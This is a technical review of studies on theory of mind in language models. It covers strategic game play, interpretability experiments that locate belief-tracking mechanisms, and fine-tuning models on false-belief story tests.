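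That last result also weakens their case. A model that plays badly when it is given the opponent's next move has trouble using information, perhaps because the prompt is long or the payoffs are confusing, and this may have nothing to do with theory of mind. Another problem is that the simple program does very well on the measure of functional theory of mind with no notion of beliefs or intentions. It only learns which moves score well and counts what the opponent has done. The distilled R1 model did slightly better than the program, even though it predicted poorly.

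Riemer and colleagues accept that a player can adapt without an explicit model of its partner, and say that whether it adapts matters more than how. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to let a model negotiate on someone's behalf, but it means good play is not evidence that a model has inferred what anyone believes. They also concede that reinforcement learning would easily fix the failures in these games, so a model that wins them after fine-tuning may have learned no more about other players than the simple program did.

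### Levels of reasoning

Researchers can tell what a player has inferred only in games where different inferences lead to different moves. In the classic example, a guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and might pick anything, so level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches zero, the equilibrium, as *k* grows.

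Playing well means reasoning one step further than the other players, which requires some idea of how far they go. The player who reasons furthest doesn't usually win. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, guesses averaged 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. A level 2 guess would have been closest, and a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have done worse than one who stopped at level 1.

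When players repeat the game, they can learn this from experience. For example, the others' guesses might average 36 in the first round and 24 in the second.

- **Reinforcement learning** means repeating whatever has paid off, without representing the other players at all.
- **Fictitious play** means expecting others to go on as they have so far. A fictitious player expects 30, the average of the two rounds, and guesses 20.
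- **Influence play** means allowing for the fact that the others are learning too. They also expect 30 and will guess 20, so an influence player guesses 13.3.

The name "influence play" makes more sense with two players, because each learns from the other's moves. After making a move, a player can anticipate how the opponent will react to it.

Researchers can also work backwards from a player's moves to the strategy that best explains them. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHBench* for six older models, including GPT-4o, across 15 games. They preferred it to counting points because a player who predicts the opponent perfectly can still score less if the payoffs favour the opponent. The models' average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.2, and rose for every model when the prompt included the results of past rounds.

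### GPT-5 against human players

Sohail and colleagues applied the same approach to newer models in August 2026, comparing 2,099 model agents with 251 people. Each agent was one run of Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 through a game.

In the first game, the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee did best to work when the employer inspected and to shirk otherwise. Over 150 rounds, the employer was a program that used influence play, with settings fitted to earlier human players. Its learning rate was 0.3, so each round moved its estimate of the chance that the employee would work three-tenths of the way towards the employee's latest choice. If the estimate was 50 per cent and the employee shirked, it fell to 35 per cent, before any allowance for the program's own influence on the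 employee. An employee who kept shirking could therefore expect more and more inspections.

Sohail and colleagues also prompted models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, as Akata and colleagues had. They didn't do this with GPT-5, which already reasons before answering.

| Player | Average payoff, standard prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
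|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| Humans | about 27 | – | – |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the other combinations of model and prompt did significantly worse. The prompt helped all three models that received it, which Sohail and colleagues attribute to better reasoning about the opponent. That may explain GPT-4.1's improvement, but it can't fully explain Gemini's, because Gemini's predictions were worse than a coin toss.

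Much of the prediction prompt's benefit may have come simply from breaking the models' habit of almost never working, whether or not their predictions were any good. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, which is a very poor strategy against an employer who learns. With the prediction prompt, they worked in 40 and 47 per cent of rounds and changed their choice far more often.

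Sohail and colleagues then fitted the three learning strategies, and an equilibrium strategy with no learning, to each group's choices. Influence play best explained the choices of the humans and GPT-5. Without the prediction prompt, reinforcement learning fit DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, while no learning strategy fit Gemini better than the equilibrium strategy. With the prompt, fictitious play fit DeepSeek best, and influence play fit GPT-4.1 and Gemini best.

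Because the best of four explanations can still be a poor one, the researchers also checked whether each winning strategy would reproduce the behaviour it was supposed to explain. It did for the humans. For GPT-5, it reproduced the payoffs and how often the model worked, but not how often it switched. For DeepSeek under the standard prompt, it failed badly, producing an employee who worked 66 per cent of the time, when DeepSeek worked 1.4 per cent of the time. Gemini's label of "influence player" is doubtful, because a player who understood how the employer learned should have predicted the employer's choices better than chance, and Gemini did not.

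The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as neutral letters for the models. The opponents were programs playing at level 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 scored much higher than the humans. With each extra level of opponent, people's payoff fell by about 0.03 points per round and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. This time the prediction prompt made no significant difference to DeepSeek's overall payoff, although it reduced the decline against higher-level opponents.

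Another model, which estimates from round to round how sophisticated a player thinks the opponent is, supported the same conclusion. GPT-5's choices most often fitted reasoning one level above the opponent's, whichever opponent it faced. The human participants clearly did this only against the simplest opponent. However, these estimates exclude the 45 per cent of rounds in which no single level stood out, and agents who matched the right level more often did not earn significantly more.

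GPT-5 won under conditions that favoured it. People had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and a prompt that listed the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same history would have made the comparison fairer.

Sohail and colleagues also conclude that correlations between their fitted numbers and behavior are interpretable only for the human participants. In the inspection game, people with a higher estimated weight on second-order beliefs switched more often and earned more, which suggests that the estimate measures something real. Copies of one model given the same prompt hardly differ from one another, so there is almost nothing to correlate. This also makes the sample of 2,099 less informative than it sounds, because running GPT-5 another hundred times gives a more precise estimate of how it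 plays with that prompt but doesn't add any different players to the sample.

### Whether the fitted strategies are real

A strategy can fit a model's moves even if the model didn't use it to choose them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), a study of hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs, makes the same point, and several other studies from 2026 give reasons to take it seriously.

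Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined 1,855 games between seven models, which they had first reported in March. Reasoning models often used up their limit of 1,024 tokens before they answered, and the software then filled in a default move without flagging it. In one game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6, announces a number at least that high, and may challenge the other's announcement as a bluff. Kimi K2's move was the default on 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in this game, so the "rationality" score first reported for it almost entirely reflected the default. In an auction game, the default happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to play perfectly.

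After removing the invalid moves, Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their main findings. They still found that models differ greatly in how often they bluff when they draw a low number, from 11 to 73 per cent. The assumption that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium-based account they tried. That rate can depend on how the game is described. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 per cent of low draws under the original instructions and on 65 to 67 per cent under two drier descriptions of the same game, while Claude Haiku stayed at 58 or 59 per cent under all three.

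The missing answers are unlikely to affect Sohail and colleagues' study, which set no token limit and forced models to give a valid move. The fixed rates matter more generally, because a model's choices are not evidence for a theory about beliefs if a habit explains them equally well.

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models have such habits, and that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then sticks to it. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, in 360 combinations of settings. In the guessing game, larger models tended to guess lower, but the largest one guessed 44.44 at every temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). That is 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice, which doesn't match any level in the usual scheme.

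Teo's main evidence is a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of an allowance of 20. Models of every size increased their contributions slightly on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens. When Teo told the largest model what the others would give on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do, by roughly half a token or more for each extra token the others would give. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, but did not stop giving when the prompt announced the last round. So a model's sensible response to being told what others will give doesn't show that it will form and revise such expectations itself as it plays.

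The flat contributions are weaker evidence than they look, because the model played in groups of its own copies. People's contributions fall partly because generous players react when others give less. If four copies all give about the same, even a player that revised its beliefs every round would have little reason to change its contribution. Teo also studied only one older model family, and notes that other researchers have found last-round defection in more capable models.

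In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 in September using a game with fifty agents. Each agent had a private value between 0 and 49 for taking part in a project. In each of six rounds, the agents saw a price and decided whether to join. Joining paid the private value, plus a bonus for every participant, minus the price. If everyone reasons perfectly, the number who join depends only on the current price, not on past rounds or the order of the prices.

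Both did. The table gives the typical gap between the actual number of participants and the perfectly rational number, when the bonus was small.

| Order of prices | Gap with no history shown | Gap with three past rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Jumping ("converging") | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping ("diverging") | 17.2 | 3.3 |

In a separate test with unconnected prices and no history, the gap was 6.7. The converging sequence ended no better than this, while steady trends brought GPT-5 close to the rational answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly extending a trend rather than working out what the others would do. With a bonus three times as large, the gaps were generally wider, and the converging sequence again ended near the figure for unconnected prices.

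The results rule out GPT-5 solving the game afresh each round. But the diverging sequence had no steady trend either, and its history cut the gap to half that for unconnected prices. The benchmark is also questionable, because past rounds are irrelevant only if all the other players are perfectly rational, and the other agents, which also ran on GPT-5, were not. A player who notices that turnout has been higher than the theory predicts, and adjusts, has learned something true about the others. Riemer and colleagues want models to have this ability, but this design counts relying on it as a failure to reason.

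### Games that separate the levels

Many familiar games are poor measures of depth of reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock, so a single move cannot distinguish level 0 from level 3. Another problem is that solutions to famous games are all over the internet.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games to avoid both problems. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. In another game, five players sit in a ring, and players at successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13,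 so a model can't find the right choice just by subtracting the same number each time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played against opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation, and had to infer the level. The table gives the range across the four models.

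| Game | Correct when told the level (%) | Correct when shown past moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91 | 81–91 |
| Five-player ring | 41–87 | 55–66 |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93 | 10–18 |
| Dividing 20 between two players | 49–88 | 0.5–2.5 |

Sonnet has the lowest score in every row of the first column. Beyond level 4, it tended to stop one step short, although the steps it did take were correct. The other three models usually followed the chain to the right depth, which is further than people have gone in experiments. The payoffs were new, so memory of published solutions can't easily explain this. These models can clearly reason recursively about another player when told how deep to go.

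Zhang and Sarkar interpret the second column as a sharp loss of accuracy when models must infer the level from play. In the last row, however, the scoring is probably at fault. Each player asks for a share of 20. If the two requests add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80 per cent of that request and the other gets nothing. The paper's formula for the random variation implies that a level-1 opponent asks for 19 only about 41 per cent of the time, and usually for less. Against such an opponent, the "correct" reply of 18 would earn about 5.9 points on average, while asking for 15 would earn about 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the moves it saw would be marked wrong. In the 50-to-70 game, the same formula implies that a level-1 opponent chooses 68 about 96 per cent of the time, and the models did very well. They can evidently infer an opponent's level when the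 moves make it clear, and the near-zero scores don't show that they fail when the moves are noisier.

Zhang and Sarkar also checked how often the models referred to the opponent's view of them in their reasoning traces, as in "the opponent expects me to choose X". DeepSeek did so in 66 per cent of trials with past moves and Sonnet in 6 per cent. All four models were more accurate in trials where they reasoned this way than in those where they didn't. Sonnet's accuracy was 40 per cent compared with 19, and DeepSeek's was 21 per cent compared with 10. This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the higher accuracy, since models may reason this way more often when the opponent's moves are easy to interpret. The prediction prompt in the inspection game was closer to a proper experiment, because the researchers decided which agents received it. Payoffs rose with that prompt even for models whose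 predictions were no better than guesses.

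## Measurements inside the network: how models solve false-belief tasks

A model's answers about a story, or its moves in a game, often fit several explanations equally well. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses fairly small models and very simple stories.

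### Attention heads, probes and patching

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to, and the list at the last token determines which word comes next. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. At each token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. For example, if a story ends with a question about where Alice will look for a truck, a head can copy "Elm Avenue" from the first sentence. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that several of these studies use, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in total.

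A probe is a small classifier trained on a component's output. If **x** is the list of numbers that one head produces, the probe computes σ(**w**·**x** + *b*). Training determines **w** and *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that a statement matches what a character believes. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the head's output contains that information in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

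Patching tests whether the output of one part of a model, such as an attention head, affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save one head's output from the first run, and substitute it for the same head's output in the second. If the answer changes as predicted, that output helps to determine the answer. Researchers usually measure the change in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. In a related method called steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to a component's output.

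### Probes for what is true and what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for separate representations of the facts and of a character's beliefs about them. In one of their stories, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of her or without her noticing. They paired each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether the barista would believe it. In Mistral-7B, probes on the best attention heads were 98 per cent accurate for truth and 78 per cent accurate for the barista's belief, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

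Zhu and colleagues describe these as representations of the beliefs of "self and others", but "self" seems to overstate the finding. The "self" label is just whether the statement is true in the story, so the probe shows that the model has followed the plot, not that it attributes a belief to itself.

They then steered the model along a direction that picks out false statements the character believes. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

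| Correct answers (%) | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering improved Mistral's results a good deal. DeepSeek mostly traded one kind of error for the other, and steering it in a random direction did slightly better on the last column, at 40 per cent. Steering made both models more likely to treat the character as mistaken, even when she had seen everything. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added the effect of the word "thinks".

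The direction did carry over to other questions. It raised Mistral's accuracy from 30 to 40 per cent on false-belief questions about what a character would do, and from 64 to 71 per cent on false-belief items from ToMi, whose stories look quite different. Mistral's score on a general knowledge exam barely changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this kind of carry-over as a sign that the representations matter for behaviour, and adds that they become more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models. However, all of these tasks involve an outdated belief, so the direction might represent either belief or being out of date.

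*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take video as well as text. The videos show two agents moving around a grid of rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes again found heads whose outputs separated correct from incorrect accounts of an agent's perspective, and steering those heads raised scores.

The gains are hard to interpret. LLaVA-Next-Video's rate of getting both versions of a story right rose from 0.8 to 22 per cent, but guessing independently on each version would give 25. Qwen2-VL's figures are inconsistent. A model that gets 60.4 per cent of true-belief items and 97.4 per cent of false-belief items right must get both right in at least 57.8 per cent of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2. The results for the unmodified models are clearer. Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every first-order false-belief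 item correctly but only 6.2 per cent of the true-belief ones, so the imbalance found in text models also occurs when models are given video.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

A task that has the same structure as a false-belief story but involves no minds can help show whether a mechanism is specific to belief. Deborah Zaitchik published one for children in 1990, the outdated-photograph task. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used it with Qwen2.5-14B in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, and added a third version in computer code.

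In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to answer where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the code version, a Python program creates a list `a`, copies it with `b = a.copy()`, and changes an item in `a`. The question is what value that item has in `b`. It still has the old value, because `b` is a separate copy. If the program used `b = a` instead, both names would refer to the same list, so the item would change in `b` too.

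Each version has a counterpart in which the record is up to date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or `b` is only a second name. Sahin and colleagues use "divergence" for the case where the record and the world have come apart. They paired prompts so that they could separate divergence from the answer itself, as in these examples:

| What differs | First prompt | Second prompt | Predicted answer to the second after patching |
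|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, seen (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Answer | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, unseen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, seen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

In the top row, both prompts have the answer "Elm", so patching a head that only carried the answer would change nothing. Patching a head that carries the information that a belief is out of date should make the model treat Alice as having missed the move and answer "Juniper", which neither prompt would produce by itself.

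Sahin and colleagues patched all 1,920 heads, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. The heads that mattered for divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those for the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads mattered for both. When divergence and answer changed together, the effect of patching each head was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate experiments. The correlation across heads was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. Because most heads do very little, a few strong ones could produce a high correlation, so the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer as a control. The shuffled correlation never exceeded 0.45. Gemma-2-27B showed the same order of layers, and the corresponding correlation was 0.99.

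Mostly the same heads responded to divergence in all three versions. Strikingly, their effects in the belief version correlated more strongly with those in the Python code version (0.87) than with those in the photograph version (0.76). The correlation between the photograph and code versions was 0.85.

The same heads could still be doing different things in each task, so Sahin and colleagues also tried steering. For 22 of the divergence heads, they computed the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date records, separately for each task, and used these differences as steering directions. On belief prompts, the photograph direction moved the answer by 23.2 logits, the belief direction by 20.9 and the code direction by 15.6, all relative to a random direction of the same size. The next table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

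| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The 111 per cent figure is strong evidence that the tasks share something that affects the answer, though the lower figures elsewhere in the table suggest that they don't share everything. It doesn't show that photographs work better than beliefs. Twenty logits multiply the odds by nearly 500 million, and a difference of two or three logits hardly matters at that size. The researchers also rescaled each borrowed direction to the size of the difference in the task they were testing, so the result concerns the direction and not its natural strength.

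### How the signal affects the answer

Sahin and colleagues think the divergence signal works like a pointer that determines where later heads fetch the answer from. They tested this by steering the model just before layer 42 and measuring attention in 26 of the later heads. Before steering, these heads put 11.5 per cent of their attention on the old location and 3.5 per cent on the current one in false-belief prompts. Steering reversed which location received more attention, and the opposite edit did the same in true-belief prompts.

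The effect on the final answer was weaker. At the strength they chose, steering made the model give the old location on 31 per cent of true-belief prompts and the current location on only 5 per cent of false-belief prompts. Restoring the later heads' original queries undid 58 per cent of the shift in logits on true-belief prompts and 21 per cent on false-belief prompts. The signal therefore seems to work partly by directing attention, though this leaves much of the shift unexplained.

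In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first in the text, so a head that registered "use the first location" would look just like one that registered divergence. The code prompts help separate these explanations because the position of the queried item can vary. In those prompts, the outputs of the divergence heads tracked the difference between copying a list and giving it a second name much more closely than they tracked position. In more complicated programs, the outputs correlated more strongly with position than with divergence, but patching still worked about as well when the researchers matched the position of the answer exactly. Position alone therefore can't explain the results. However, the copied list in these programs is always the outdated one, so "separate copy" and "out of date" remain hard to tell apart.

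### What may still be specific to belief

Sahin and colleagues caution that finding a shared mechanism doesn't rule out others specific to belief. They tested first-order beliefs in three story templates, with one change to the world in each. They didn't test intentions, desires or nested beliefs. A very abstract template for such stories could still explain the results.

Patching heads at the last token also makes the final stage of the computation easiest to see. A photograph is out of date if the truck moves after somebody takes it, and a reader can get this directly from the text. Alice's belief is out of date only if she didn't see the move or hear about it, which a reader has to infer from what happened to her. If the model makes this inference at earlier tokens, the patching would show only the result.

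Other research suggests that a model does some of this processing earlier, as it reads the story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside "coffee". When the model is asked about Carla's cup, it brings the same marks to the end of the prompt and uses attention to look up the matching drink. The researchers call this a lookback.

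Their best evidence is again an answer that neither prompt would give. They patched from a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla's drink came first and was tea. Patching at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to the original question from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story, as expected if patching transferred a pointer to the first drink. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if it transferred the drink itself.

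When Bob can't see what Carla does, the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". Adding that Bob can observe her changes it to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues produced this change in the model's answer by patching the sentence about who sees whom in layers 10 to 23, well before the answer appears at the last token. They analysed only stories the model had answered correctly, and the stories state explicitly who can observe whom, which makes the inference easier. Even so, the photograph and code tasks don't obviously require this step.

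Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, draw a similar distinction. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models store the believed and real colours in the same way, and a separate signal at the end of the question selects which colour to report. Belief and reality have different signals, and the belief signal was a poor substitute for the reality signal. When they removed the belief signal from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96 per cent to zero.

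This experiment compares belief only with reality, so it cannot show whether the mechanism is specific to belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, also includes paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A signal learned from one of these could control the others, and belief did not stand out. This independently supports the idea that models treat a belief as one more record that may differ from the facts.

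In the companion paper, however, the text states every belief. In the first paper, Steele and colleagues also used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 per cent of cases, but when the text stated a belief, adding information about who saw what had almost no effect. Models with 3 billion weights couldn't do the Carol task reliably, and the companion paper's main experiments used models of about that size. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how a model works out what somebody believes.

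Even that step might be general rather than specific to reasoning about beliefs. If someone switches off a security camera before the truck moves, the camera's record is also outdated, and working this out requires no theory of mind. None of these studies compared false beliefs with outdated records of this kind.

### Comparison with the human brain

In people, a region called the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Neuroscientists have usually taken this as evidence of dedicated machinery for reasoning about minds, according to Sahin and colleagues. Activity there also reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. The divergence heads in Qwen show almost the reverse pattern, responding much more to whether a record is outdated than to whether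 it belongs to a mind.

The contrast is suggestive but not exact, because brain scans compare how active a region is during two tasks, while patching measures how much a component affects an answer. The interpretation of the scans is also disputed. In 2011, Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked whether the comparison measures theory of mind or working memory.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the neuroscientists' procedure more directly to 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. They selected the 1 per cent of units (single numbers in the layers' outputs) that most strongly distinguished the two sets of stories, and set them to zero. On three story tests, this did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units or those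 with the lowest activation. Removing units selected by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems reduced performance on the same tests more.

This agrees with the domain-general account, but a procedure that selects the wrong units would give the same result. On the MATH benchmark, removing the least active units hurt performance more than removing the supposed mathematical ones, so the procedure evidently didn't work well there. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of stories, with 100 new items per condition. They did find units that matter for theory of mind, and suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Until someone explains why the two sets of results differ, neither is a good reason to think that models have, or lack, an equivalent of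 the human region.

### What a shared mechanism would mean for training

If models use the same machinery for false-belief stories and copied lists, a better false-belief score after fine-tuning may reflect better state tracking in general. That would be useful, but calling it better theory of mind would be misleading. Tasks about outdated photographs and copied variables would make good controls. If scores on these tasks rose along with the belief scores, general tracking would be a likely explanation. If only the belief scores rose, the model might have improved at working out what characters know, or it might have learned a shortcut in the stories, and further tests would be needed to tell which.

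A shared mechanism also means that training on code or other non-social tasks could conceivably improve false-belief scores. None of these studies tested this by fine-tuning, and steering is a poor substitute. Steering shows that a model's existing computations respond to a signal from another task, whereas fine-tuning changes those computations. The change could be a sharper divergence signal, a stronger tendency to treat characters as mistaken, or something unrelated to either.

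Any such transfer would probably be limited to tasks that involve comparing a record with the world. Sahin and colleagues expect their pattern to extend to other theory-of-mind tasks only where success depends on that comparison. A model can't work out what Alice wants, or how she will react when she finds Elm Avenue empty, just from the fact that her information is out of date.

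## Training on story tests: large gains on the test, disputed gains beyond it

Since late 2024, several research groups have fine-tuned language models on story tests. Scores on the test used for training nearly always rise, sometimes by more than 60 points, but the groups disagree about how much of the improvement carries over to other tests. The models in these studies have at most about eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

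### From sampled answers to a changed model

In reinforcement learning on a story test, the model writes several answers to each question (sixteen in Lu and colleagues' study), each with its own reasoning trace. A program gives each answer a format reward for following the layout and a correctness reward for matching the official answer. The training algorithm then compares the rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

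For the last step, most of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which judges each answer against the others in its group. If an answer earns reward *r*, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model reads that Felix moved the torch from the toolbox to the bucket while Noor was away, and writes eight answers about where she will look. With the rewards from Lu and colleagues, the result might be:

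| Sampled answers | Reward for each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, in the right layout | 3 | +1.22 |
| 3 wrong, in the right layout | −1 | −0.41 |
| 2 in the wrong layout | −3 | −1.22 |

The rewards sum to 9 − 3 − 6 = 0, so their average is 0. Their standard deviation is √((27 + 3 + 18)/8) = √6, or about 2.45. The update raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other five, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

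If all eight of the model's answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *ZenGen* (2026) therefore keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

In the example, one of the three correct answers might reason that Noor left before Felix moved the torch, and another that the story mentions the toolbox first. Both earn 3 points, so training makes both kinds of reasoning more likely. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to train the reasoning more directly, by having the model learn to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives, believes and does. For example, if a barista believes a pitcher holds oat milk, the barista will use it in a latte.

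### Training on stories about moved objects

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) used their ExploreToM generator to produce both a test and training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions paired with answers, then tested it on five other datasets.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (a score from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
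| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains are largest on the tests that most resemble the training stories. The generator can produce every type of event found in ToMi and Hi-ToM, so those tests differed from the training data mainly in their wording and, in Hi-ToM, in their third- and fourth-order questions. BigToM and OpenToM, whose stories come from language models, improved less. Sclar and colleagues think FANToM didn't improve because its dialogues can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training data only went up to 300. Strict marking may also explain FANToM's near-zero scores, since it would hide a modest improvement on individual questions.

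They also varied the share of training stories in which at least one question requires theory of mind, from none to all of them. Models needed a high share to score well on ToMi. This is some evidence that false-belief training does more than improve general object tracking, since stories without differing beliefs also give practice in tracking. It isn't decisive, because a model trained only on stories where everyone knows where the object is might learn to always give the actual location. When the researchers generated simple stories at random, without selecting for differing beliefs, the characters' beliefs never differed in 78 to 87 per cent of them.

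Lu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same 3,200 questions. Hi-ToM's script supplied 2,000, which went up to the third order, and ExploreToM supplied the other 1,200. They left out yes/no questions because an imbalance in the answers had harmed learning in early trials. "Yes" is the right answer to 22 per cent of all ExploreToM questions and "no" to only 4 per cent.

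| Qwen2.5 model | Fourth order: before (%) | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | ToMi: before (%) | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |

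GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46.2 per cent on the fourth-order questions and 62.0 on ToMi. After training, the half-billion-parameter model scored far higher than GPT-4o on the fourth-order questions, and slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Supervised fine-tuning, which does not reward reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning or better. Both results would be surprising if the questions required reasoning through four levels of nested beliefs. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states.

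Gaps of a few points between the two methods mean little, because results varied a lot from run to run. For example, after supervised fine-tuning, a long-context version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 per cent on fourth-order questions when trained on 800 questions, 64.7 per cent with 1,600 and 93.7 per cent with 3,200.

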